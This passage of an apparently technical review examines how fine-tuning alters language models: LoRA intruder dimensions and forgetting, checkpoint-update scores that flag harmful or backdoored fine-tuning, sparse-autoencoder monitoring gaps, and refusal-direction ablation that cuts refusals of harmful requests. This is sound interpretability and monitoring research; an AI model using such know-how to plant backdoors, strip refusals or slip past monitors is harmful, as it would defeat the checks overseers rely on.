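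An intruder dimension can also be less new than the word "intruder" suggests. An equal blend of m pretrained singular vectors has a cosine of 1/√m with each, so a blend of as few as five counts as an intruder at ε = 0.5. The trainable block that Yu and colleagues used could blend 300 leading vectors into one that has a cosine of 0.058 with each. Their method could therefore create intruder dimensions even though it was designed to stay within the pretrained directions, because the intruder definition compares individual vectors rather than the space they span.

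*VeFA* (2025) proposes an alternative definition based on spanned spaces, partly because cosines between singular vectors can change under natural symmetries of neural networks, such as reordering the neurons. That objection matters less when comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy, because both start with their neurons in the same order. The possibility of blending is a better reason to look at spaces as well as single vectors.

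### How intruders arise and grow

Intruders appear gradually. Shuttleworth and colleagues followed one LoRA-trained matrix over many training steps and found that the singular values of its intruders grew, moving them up the ranking, while their directions kept changing. Comparing only the weights before and after training would show a new vector near the top, but not that it had risen from among the weak ones.

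One cause is the way LoRA filters the training signal. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, and η the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the first full fine-tuning step changes the matrix by −ηG. Because B starts at zero, LoRA's first step changes the matrix by the following amount, where A₀ is the random starting value of A:

−η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

The factor A₀ᵀA₀ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in r random input directions. Later steps also change A, but the rank of the update never exceeds r.

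Multiplying two trained matrices can make the update still more uneven, because a direction that is strong in both B and A becomes much stronger in the product. Fixing A at random values with equal singular values and training only B sharply reduced the number of leading intruders.

Higher learning rates also produced more intruder dimensions, as did more training data at rank 8. The scaling constant α had a large effect at high ranks. With α set to twice the rank, RoBERTa had few or no intruder dimensions at rank 64. With α fixed at 8, it had them at every rank, and the effective rank of a rank-768 update stayed below 50, so an update can be concentrated even when the chosen rank is high.

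Shuttleworth and colleagues illustrate the effect by adding a random direction to a matrix, scaled to exceed the matrix's largest singular value. The new direction is nearly perpendicular to all the old singular vectors and ranks above them. In practice, a weaker update may be enough to create an intruder that ranks lower. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) examines how strong an update must be to create an intruder and uses the result to predict which layers will contain them.

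### Whether intruders cause forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting mainly as the increase in loss on text like the model's pretraining data. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI at rank 8 with several learning rates and took measurements after each epoch. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971 for these models and 0.59 for the LLaMA2-7B models. The number of intruders had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the new task in either case.

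The 0.971 correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The reported p-values imply about 15 measurements for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B, and these include successive epochs of the same runs, which are not independent. Higher learning rates and longer training also increase the size of the update, which could raise both the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting.

The researchers therefore intervened on the weights. In each matrix they took the intruder with the largest singular value, with vectors uᵢ and vᵢ and singular value σᵢ, and changed its strength:

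W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Setting λ to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table gives the results for LLaMA2-7B as percentage changes in task accuracy and in the forgetting that fine-tuning caused.

| Training data | LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
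| | 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Magicoder (code) | 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |
| | 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −4.3 | −12.8 |

In one of the best cases, the rank-256 mathematics model, weakening the intruders to 0.3 of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by only 0.1 per cent. The same change reduced the rank-16 model's accuracy by 15 per cent. Weakening them to 0.7 was more dependable, reducing accuracy by at most 2.7 per cent in any of the six models.

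As a control, the researchers weakened a neighbouring pretrained singular vector of similar strength in the RoBERTa models. Forgetting increased, and accuracy fell more than when they weakened an intruder. Strengthening the intruders by half increased forgetting but barely changed task accuracy. Together, these tests are strong evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting and are often stronger than necessary for the task.

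The tests don't show that intruders account for most of LoRA's forgetting. The abstract describes the forgetting as "vastly localized" to them, but in most tests weakening the intruders removed less than half of it. For RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI at rank 1, weakening the top intruders to a tenth of their strength removed only 13 per cent of the forgetting and reduced accuracy by 19 per cent. Multiplying the whole LoRA update by 0.1 would have brought that model almost back to its starting point. The intruder's component of the matrix evidently contains some pretrained structure too, which the intervention weakens along with LoRA's changes.

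Weakening an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning, so the better results should also be compared with scaling back the entire update. If a uniform reduction gave the same trade-off between forgetting and accuracy, the intruder would not be special. *The Intruder Threshold* partly addresses this. In interventions of equal size, the layers predicted to be above its threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those below it. A rule that limits the update in each layer also reduced forgetting by 62 per cent in the most fragile model, without reducing performance on the task.

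### Six tasks in a row

Intruders may do more harm when a developer fine-tunes the same model repeatedly. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence: MultiNLI, duplicate questions, sentiment, social reasoning, pronoun resolution and fact checking. After each task they merged the LoRA update into the weights and started the next task with a new adapter. They then tested the model on all six tasks, retraining a separate classification head for each.

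LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task just after training on it. As the models learned new tasks, LoRA models of every rank lost performance on earlier tasks much faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and those with the lowest ranks lost it fastest. Each task added its own intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, while the leading singular vectors of the fully fine-tuned model stayed close to the pretrained ones.

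The researchers retrained the classification heads, so the decline cannot be explained by a mismatch between the old heads and the new activations. Information about the earlier tasks had become harder to read from the model, which means some of it was lost and not just represented differently. The evidence that intruders caused this decline is only correlational, since low-rank adapters also differ from full fine-tuning in other ways. Weakening the accumulated intruders at the end of the sequence would test this directly. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids the problem, because each one starts from the original weights.

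### Keeping the leading vectors and still forgetting more

After a single task, though, full fine-tuning usually forgets more than LoRA. It did so on all six RoBERTa tasks, even though task accuracy was about equal. Biderman and colleagues had already found that LoRA forgets less when trained on mathematics and code, but their LoRA models had also learned less. It seems odd that full fine-tuning forgets more, since it preserves the leading singular vectors better.

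The likely explanation is that the top ten singular vectors are a small part of the matrix. Full fine-tuning can leave all ten in place and still make small changes in hundreds of weaker directions, where the perturbation bound guarantees little. A rank-8 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 input coordinates doesn't change the output for any input perpendicular to A's eight rows, and those inputs form a 4,088-dimensional space. The adapter may change the matrix severely along a few directions, but much of the matrix's behaviour stays the same. A few large changes can do less total harm than many small ones after one task, but they may add up by the time six adapters have been merged.

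Yu and colleagues' removal experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this, although their models often stayed accurate without most of the weaker directions. They measured accuracy on four classification tasks. Predicting ordinary text draws on a much wider range of knowledge, so it could depend on directions that a sentiment classifier doesn't use. Restoring only the weaker components of a fully fine-tuned model to their pretrained values would show whether changes to those components cause the forgetting.

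LoRA's advantage also depends on the settings. RoBERTa models with many intruders forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model at high learning rates, and also at high ranks when α was fixed at 8. Methods that limit the rotation of pretrained singular vectors could prevent intruders, but the single-task results show why that alone does not guarantee less forgetting.

### The direction of the accumulated update

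Singular vectors describe each matrix separately, but one can also treat the whole update, across all matrices, as a single long vector and examine its direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, did this for four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. They then averaged the updates from the compliance group to get a reference vector μ_C, and the updates from the other two groups combined to get μ_N.

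To score another checkpoint, they find the non-negative amounts of the two references that best reproduce its update:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, and s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

A score near 1 means the update resembles harmful compliance more than harmless training. The researchers trained 190 LoRA versions of each model on mixtures with 0 to 100 per cent harmful examples. The rank correlation between the share of harmful examples and the score was 0.986 to 0.992. In matched runs with the same prompts, the score also separated models trained to comply from models trained to refuse, so it reflects the behaviour a model is trained to produce and not just exposure to harmful text.

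Most of these checkpoints come from the ends of separate runs, but in one experiment Bao and colleagues also saved checkpoints during training, after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps, with five runs for each combination of model and objective. The updates grew substantially under all three objectives. The score was consistently higher for harmful compliance, and in six of the eight harmless combinations it stayed flat or fell.

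The score's independence from update size follows partly from its definition, because doubling an update doubles both γ_C and γ_N and leaves s the same. The experiment also shows that updates with different objectives kept different directions as they grew. It doesn't show whether those directions strengthen pretrained singular vectors or introduce new ones, because the score doesn't use the singular vectors of W₀.

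LoRA and full fine-tuning produced similar behaviour through very different changes to the weights. In three of the four models, the direction that separated harmful from harmless training under LoRA was almost perpendicular to the one under full fine-tuning, with cosines of 0.003 to 0.006. In OLMo 3 the cosine was 0.951, and the researchers do not explain the exception. Yet references from either method still ranked checkpoints from the other by their harmful share, with correlations of at least 0.916. The score depends only on the relative amounts of the two references, so even a slight overlap may be enough to rank the checkpoints if it is consistent.

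The method detects only the kinds of change it has reference runs for. Bao and colleagues also trained models with a backdoor, a trigger word that causes toxic answers. The original score ranked a backdoored model above a clean one only 23 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. After they added 24 backdoored reference runs for each model, the figure rose to 72 per cent.

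## Whether the original model's features keep their meaning

A probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) built on the original model remains reliable after fine-tuning only if the relevant geometry stays in place. For an SAE, this means both that the old features can still reconstruct the new activations and that the same text still activates the same features. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from testing only one of these conditions.

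### Feature readings during full fine-tuning

The MultiNLI run described earlier was one of Chopra's four runs on Gemma 3 1B IT. The table gives the average cosine similarity to the starting model at layer 22 for both the activations and the feature lists from the largest SAE.

| Training data | Activations, first checkpoint | Activations, end | Features, first checkpoint | Features, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
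| MultiNLI (sentence inference) | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | – | 0.976 | – | 0.873 |

The first three runs used 2,000 examples each, with the first checkpoint after 400. The tool-calling run used only 50 examples, and Chopra measured it once.

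On MultiNLI, about 73 per cent of the activations' total fall in similarity had happened by the first checkpoint, compared with 59 per cent for the feature lists. The shares were 78 and 71 per cent on GSM8K, and 80 and 81 per cent on WildJailbreak. Most of the change therefore came early in every run, but on MultiNLI and GSM8K the feature lists kept changing after the activations had largely settled. Similarity wasn't measured before 400 examples, so we can't tell whether the early change was a jump in the first few updates. Chopra used no warm-up (a period of small initial learning rates), which makes an abrupt start more likely.

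The readings of the original model's features also changed in early layers. At layer 7, activation similarity ended at 0.996 to 0.998 in the three longer runs, but feature similarity was only 0.874 to 0.898.

The paper's introduction and results table give different final figures for the MultiNLI features. At layers 7, 13 and 22, the introduction gives 0.900, 0.847 and 0.509, while the table gives 0.874, 0.830 and 0.557. Chopra doesn't explain the difference. The results text repeats the table's values, so those are probably the intended ones.

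### Whether thresholds exaggerate the change

In these SAEs, a feature stays at zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose four features have a threshold of 1 and inputs of 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and fine-tuning changes the inputs to 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1. The cosine between the two sets of inputs is 0.98, but the cosine between the feature lists is 0 because the first two features have switched off and the last two have switched on. Real lists contain features far above their thresholds, which keep the similarity higher, but the same effect could account for some of the drop.

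The SAE also subtracts a constant offset, typically close to the average activation, before it computes the features. The raw cosine keeps this shared component, which could explain part of the gap between 0.960 and 0.557.

To help with the threshold problem, one could add a noise baseline by turning each original activation by the same angle as fine-tuning did, but in a random direction, and recomputing the feature list. Chopra didn't run this test, and its outcome isn't obvious. A random shift of 28 per cent of an activation's length, spread over 1,152 dimensions, typically moves it by only 0.8 per cent of its length along any one feature's input direction. That might turn very few features on or off. If so, the drop to 0.557 would mean that fine-tuning moved the activations in directions to which the dictionary is unusually sensitive. If random shifts caused a similar drop, the result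 would mainly show how fragile the readings are.

One comparison suggests that the size of the activation shift doesn't fully explain the drop in feature similarity. Tool calling and the first GSM8K checkpoint had almost the same activation similarity (0.976 and 0.975), but their feature similarities were 0.873 and 0.793. However, the two runs used different test texts, and tool calling had only 13.

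### Which features the drift switches on and off

Chopra also tried to identify the features that fine-tuning disturbs. The procedure was as follows:

1. Subtract each token's original activation from its fine-tuned one, then subtract the average of these differences.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions along which the differences vary.
3. Push 500 original activations along one of these directions at a time, by one standard deviation of the drift.
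4. Count the features that switch between zero and active.
5. Flag the directions that cause unusually many switches, look up descriptions of the ten features that switch most often, and have a language model sort them into categories such as code, reasoning and safety.

The clearest finding is that the drift was more concentrated in a single direction at layer 7 than at layer 22. The leading direction accounted for 68 to 89 per cent of the drift's variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17 to 33 per cent at layer 22. These figures exclude any shift that all tokens share, because step 1 removes it, but such a shift could also switch features.

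The findings about meaning are much weaker. Chopra concludes that safety training disturbs early layers more than other training does, because the WildJailbreak run had 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But step 5 always takes ten features per flagged direction, so these totals only show that layer 7 had three flagged directions and layer 22 had one. Feature similarity in the same run ended at 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, which suggests that the later layer changed more.

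Another claim is that fine-tuning disturbs features for computer code even on tasks that involve no code. For MultiNLI, the evidence is that four of the ten features at layer 22 concern code. One can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing what share of the whole dictionary concerns code. The share of features in each category also depends on the SAE. For tool calling at layer 22, features about unrelated trivia made up 42.5 per cent of the sample with the smallest dictionary and 12 per cent with the largest.

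Results on MultiNLI at layer 7 also suggest that the descriptions are unreliable. Ten features had a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 with the main drift direction. At most three mutually perpendicular directions could do that, because their squared cosines can't add up to more than 1. The ten features must therefore overlap heavily, yet the language model put them into four different categories. The descriptions seem to miss what the features have in common, which may be what fine-tuning changed.

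### Rebuilding a chat model's activations

Earlier work reached a more reassuring conclusion by testing whether an SAE trained on the pretrained model can still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on a middle layer of the pretrained Mistral-7B and of its instruction-tuned version. They then replaced the chat model's activations at that layer with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text. The pretrained model's SAE gave nearly the same loss as the chat model's own, although it used more active features per token. Results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

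The researchers had to leave out activations with unusually large norms, because the original SAE reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread through the rest of the model. The excluded activations made up about 0.2 per cent of the total in Mistral and came mostly from the marker that begins a text and some line breaks. Training the original SAE further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed the problem. Its initial training had taken 800 million tokens, so updating a dictionary can take far less training than replacing it.

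The SAEs did not transfer between the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 1 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large difference between the two models' weights. That fits the argument that small updates preserve the original geometry, but one failure isn't enough to establish how large an update must be to disrupt it.

Chopra cites Kissane and colleagues' work as evidence that SAEs are fragile after fine-tuning, which nearly reverses its main finding. The two sets of results are still compatible, because an SAE trained on the original model can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations well by using a different combination of features. The extra active features in Mistral suggest some substitution of this kind. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether individual features responded to the same text as before, and Chopra did not report reconstruction errors.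 Depth may also matter, since feature similarity in Gemma 3 was considerably higher at the middle layer than at layer 22.

Comparing loss with a baseline that removes a layer's activations also makes an SAE's errors look small. Mistral's chat model had a loss of 1.70 when intact and 10.37 with that layer's activations set to zero. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.13 would count as recovering 95 per cent of the difference, yet the model would on average assign the correct next token about a third less probability. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the zero baseline is unrealistic.

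### One dictionary for all checkpoints

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) train one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, because an old dictionary might fit new activations poorly. They then freeze the SAE and apply it to every checkpoint. In the main experiment, they train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and measure layer 27 of 28 at 13 points over 600 steps.

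The Jaccard overlap between the features active in the starting model and those active during fine-tuning fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. This overlap is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. Exactly 32 features are active for each input, so if the researchers computed the overlap separately for each input, 0.716 corresponds to about 27 of the 32 staying the same.

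The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Other studies also found larger changes in later layers, and these results extend that pattern to feature activations and to reinforcement learning. Much of the change came early, as in Chopra's runs, and about 86 per cent of the total strengthening of features occurred in the first 50 steps.

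The higher figure for reinforcement learning (0.716, against Chopra's 0.557 for supervised fine-tuning) doesn't show that reinforcement learning changes features less, because the two studies used different models, training data, dictionaries and scores. The pooled dictionary should also give more stable readings because its training data included the later checkpoints. It left 52 to 54 per cent of the activations' variance unexplained, so about half of the variation at this layer could have changed without affecting the readings.

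Using one dictionary keeps each feature's direction the same, but its meaning can change. For example, a direction could respond to line breaks at step 0 and to something else at step 600. The best evidence that some directions kept their role comes from an intervention in which Du, Tang and colleagues added feature directions to the starting model's activations. They used the features that training had strengthened most, which mainly respond to formatting such as paragraph breaks and mathematical delimiters.

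| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with added directions | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The starting model's later computation already responded to these directions in roughly the way the trained model's does. Random directions did not have the same effect. The change in correct answers, counted regardless of format, is within the margin of error, so the result is more about how the model presents its answers than how it reasons. Doubling the intervention's strength reduced correct answers in any format to under 1 per cent.

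A crosscoder, another kind of shared dictionary, learns one set of features and gives each feature separate directions for the starting and fine-tuned models. Earlier work with crosscoders found features that had no direction in the starting model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) addresses artifacts that the method's sparsity requirement can create. Because of these artifacts, a feature that looks new in the fine-tuned model needs a separate check.

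### Dictionaries trained on LoRA's changes

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* warns that SAEs trained on the original model may miss what an adapter adds. For this study, an independent researcher trained LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of the pretrained Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 instruction-following examples. At six layers, the researcher subtracted the original activations from the adapted ones, trained a new SAE on the differences, and searched for each new feature's closest match in Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs for the original model.

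The average cosine between a new feature and its closest match in the old dictionary was about 0.071 at every rank. The closest match is chosen from 16,384 candidates, and in 3,584 dimensions the closest of that many random directions has a cosine of about 0.067 on average, with a median of 0.066. The paper's medians range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so a typical new feature matched the old dictionary no better than a random direction would. The paper compares its average with 0, the average cosine between two random directions, which doesn't account for choosing the closest match.

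Comparing whole subspaces gives a similar result. The angles between the leading 256 directions of the two dictionaries averaged 74 degrees, and none was below 20. For two random subspaces of this size, the angles would average about 77 degrees, and hardly any would be below 59.

These results could mean that the adapters write in directions unrelated to the old features. They could also mean that many of the new SAE features never activated during training and so stayed close to their random starting directions. The cosine figures cover all 16,384 new features, and the paper doesn't report how many are ever active. Repeating the comparison with only the regularly active features would help separate these explanations.

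Two dictionaries can also differ when the model hasn't changed, because training starts from random numbers and different seeds can produce different features from the same activations. The LoRA study used one seed and had no pair of independently trained SAEs for the original model, which its author names as a priority for future work. The closest available evidence comes from Du, Tang and colleagues, who trained five different SAE designs on the same activations. The most strengthened features in the sparse designs matched one another with a cosine of only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. Matches between sparse and dense designs were close to random.

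A cosine of 0.30 is still well above 0.071, so ordinary disagreement between sparse dictionaries may not explain the whole LoRA result. But Du, Tang and colleagues compared selected features from dictionaries of complete activations, whereas the LoRA study compared a dictionary of differences with a dictionary of complete activations, which describe different things whatever their seeds. A fairer control would train two SAEs on the original model's activations and a third on the adapted model's, all with the same design but different seeds. If the third SAE matched the first two less well than they matched each other, the gap would estimate how much fine-tuning had changed the features.

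The study's second argument is that Gemma Scope reconstructed the differences with errors larger than the differences themselves. But an SAE adds a constant offset to every reconstruction, and an offset suited to complete activations can overwhelm a small difference. The pattern across layers fits this explanation, since the relative error was highest (2.2 to 2.5) at layer 5, where the differences were smallest, and fell to between 1.1 and 1.2 at layer 38, where they were about sixteen times as large.

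Someone auditing an adapted model would give the SAE the adapted activations, not their differences from the originals, as Kissane and colleagues did with chat models. The LoRA study doesn't report how well the SAE works on those activations. They had a CKA of at least 0.935 with the originals. The monitoring gap the paper describes is possible, but the adapters produced the same outputs as the original model on test prompts, so the study contains no changed behaviour that the old dictionary failed to detect.

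### Concept axes during reinforcement learning

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, track the average direction of a named concept instead of using a dictionary. They collect a model's activations for examples of the concept, scale each to length one and take the direction of their mean as the concept's axis. They measure drift as the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the old and new axes, and the concept's span as the largest cosine distance between any example and the axis.

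The researchers used reinforcement learning with LoRA to train Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, to answer questions about pictures. The axes of its visual concepts barely moved, except in the final layer, where drift reached about 0.026, or an angle of 13 degrees. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 school mathematics problems, and most of its 18 mathematical concepts stayed close to their original geometry. The clearest exception was the concept for minutes, whose span in the final measured layer shrank from 0.711 to 0.594.

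A stable axis is weak evidence that a particular concept kept its meaning, because the mean direction includes whatever all activations share. Tang and colleagues tested how well the fitted regions separate a concept's examples from other inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The visual concepts in Qwen2-VL scored between 0.504 and 0.507, so their axes may have stayed stable mainly because the model's average activation did. The mathematical concepts scored 0.607, which still allows a lot of overlap.

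The reduction in the span for minutes is also hard to interpret, because the span depends entirely on the example furthest from the axis. One unusual sentence could have caused the whole reduction. Comparing each concept's mean with the mean for all inputs would be a stricter test of whether its own direction had moved.

### Truthfulness and refusal directions

The most direct way to test a direction found in the pretrained model is to see whether it still works in the fine-tuned one. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the pretrained model with Meta's instruction-tuned version and with the Tülu 3 version, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

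Each model's truthfulness direction was its average activation for true statements minus its average for false ones. The direction was fitted on five sets of statements, on topics such as cities and inventors, and tested on a sixth. Used as a probe on the instruction-tuned model, the pretrained model's direction was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the instruction-tuned model's own. On the Tülu model, the differences ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points.

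Adding or subtracting the old direction also shifted the later models' judgements between true and false about as effectively as their own directions did, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. This is good evidence that the representation of one property stayed in place, though only for short factual statements in a fixed prompt format.

Whole activations transferred less symmetrically. When the researchers copied the pretrained model's activations for a true statement into a later model processing a false one, the later model's answer nearly always shifted towards "true". Copying activations from a later model into the pretrained model often failed. The later models could still use the old representations, but had apparently developed new ones that the pretrained model could not use.

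The result was different for refusal. The researchers computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They removed this direction from a model's activations on harmful requests, which should reduce refusals, or added it on harmless requests, which should increase them.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
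|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | no intervention | 21% | 1% |
| | pretrained | 17% | 59% |
| Tülu | no intervention | 99% | 1% |
| | Tülu | 79% | 100% |
| | pretrained | 99% | 85% |
| Instruction-tuned | no intervention | 98% | 0% |
| | instruction-tuned | 1% | 100% |
| | Tülu | 36% | 98% |
| | pretrained | 95% | 8% |

The pretrained model's refusal direction hardly worked on the instruction-tuned model and had low cosine similarity with the later models' refusal directions. Du, Li and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. A refusal monitor built from the pretrained direction would have been of little use after post-training.

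It's less clear that the feature itself moved. The pretrained model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests, so the contrast between harmful and harmless requests may mostly have captured their subject matter. Removing the direction computed from that contrast barely reduced refusals even in the pretrained model, which makes it a poor test of transfer. The direction also partly transferred, since adding it made the Tülu model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests.

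The Tülu refusal direction worked well on the instruction-tuned model, even though different developers had trained the two models separately from the same pretrained one. The two models seem to have similar refusal directions, which would be surprising if post-training had created the direction from scratch. Du, Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction worked on the pretrained model. A usable refusal direction may therefore have existed before post-training, and the pretrained model's own responses may have been a poor way to find it.

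## Whether fine-tuned models reuse existing mechanisms

Researchers have to intervene on a fine-tuned model as it runs to test whether it still uses the pretrained model's mechanisms. Such experiments have found clear cases of reuse, although the reused mechanisms often account for only part of what fine-tuning added.

### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. Each component could influence all later ones through the residual stream, but only some of these connections matter for a given task.

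Activation patching is one way to find the mechanisms a model uses for a task. An example task is completing the prompt "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q. Box F contains the" with "apple".

1. Run the model on this prompt and on a corrupted version with different objects and letters, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's output with its output from the corrupted run.
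3. Measure how far the probability of "apple" falls.

If it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the answer depended on that component's output. To test a single edge, researchers replace the component's contribution to one later component and leave it unchanged everywhere else.

Testing every edge separately would take too long in a large model, so many studies estimate the effects with edge attribution patching:

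score(u → v) = |(a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∇L|

Here a is component u's contribution to the input of component v, L measures the model's performance, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. The score is high when the corruption changes that contribution and the output is sensitive to the change. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score all edges. The estimate assumes a linear effect, so it can miss an edge whose influence levels off near the clean input. One variant reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activations.

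Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off the components or edges outside it. The share of the model's performance that remains is the circuit's faithfulness.

### The same attention heads after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the box task with seven boxes. They found 72 attention heads in pretrained LLaMA-7B that on their own matched the whole model's accuracy. They kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

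| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

Guessing gives 14 per cent, and random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero.

The heads also kept their roles. Some find the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position on, and a third group copies the object into the answer. When the researchers patched in the position signal from another prompt, where the answer was the third object listed, the model tended to name the third object in the original prompt. This held for all four models, so neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning had replaced this mechanism.

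This is good evidence that the old mechanism survived, but the old heads account for less than half of the improvement. Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved performance by 16 percentage points, and the original 72 heads account for 7 of those points in Goat and 6 in FLoat. When Prakash and colleagues searched for these two models' own circuits, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The added heads seem to do the same jobs as the originals. The size of a circuit partly depends on the researchers' choices, because the search ranks heads without giving a natural cut-off. The researchers also included every MLP in the circuit, so they could not detect whether fine-tuning changed which MLPs the model relied on.

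The researchers then copied the outputs of heads in the fine-tuned models' circuits into LLaMA-7B while it processed the same prompt. Copying the last group, which fetches the object, raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned models' full accuracy. The original network could use the new outputs without translation, which suggests that this part of the geometry stayed intact. The result doesn't show that the learning happened in these heads, because their outputs also carry any improvement made earlier in the network.

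### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely alters a pretrained capability and usually adds a minimal transformation on top of it, which they call a wrapper. With a wrapper, a network that computed f(x) before fine-tuning computes g(f(x)) afterwards, where g is simple and often sits in a few components in the later half of the network.

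In one test, researchers took a network that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. They built the fine-tuning data so that the two counts always differed by the same number, say 3, which meant the network could keep counting the old letter and add 3. Removing a few weights or neurons can restore the old behaviour, as can a little further training on the original data.

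These experiments show that fine-tuning can use a shortcut that relies on an existing capability. They don't show how often such shortcuts are available, because Jain and colleagues planted the ones they studied. Most of their networks were small transformers with capabilities specified in advance, although they also report supporting results from language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

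### Circuits at successive checkpoints

LLaMA-7B could solve two-thirds of the box problems before fine-tuning, which makes reuse more likely. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose five tasks that the pretrained models mostly failed: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing number sequences, finding least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions.

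The researchers trained Pythia-1.4B on each task with LoRA and extracted a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints, keeping the highest-scoring 5 per cent of edges. The circuits' faithfulness stayed above 80 per cent on most tasks. To measure change, they counted the nodes or edges that differed between successive checkpoints, averaged the counts, and divided by the number in the initial circuit.

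By this measure, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers. The earliest layers changed little, consistent with the earlier depth profiles. Full fine-tuning and LoRA produced very similar trends. Edges also changed more than nodes in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds new circuits mainly by rewiring existing components, rather than only adding components to an old circuit.

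Edges change more than nodes partly because of how changes are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so if fine-tuning replaces 19 of a head's 20 edges in the circuit, the head still counts as a stable node. Stable nodes are therefore weak evidence that a mechanism survived, because the same heads could be exchanging quite different information.

The edge changes also need a baseline, since the selected edges can differ between two samples of prompts even for the same model. Wang and colleagues altered 10 to 90 per cent of the prompts and recomputed the circuit to show that circuits in trained models are more stable than those in an untrained network. The same test could also measure how much of the difference between checkpoints is noise.

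Their comparison of different tasks offers another useful reference point. It counts how many of the strongest edges two circuits share.

| Circuits compared | Shared among top 100 | Shared among top 500 | Shared among top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |
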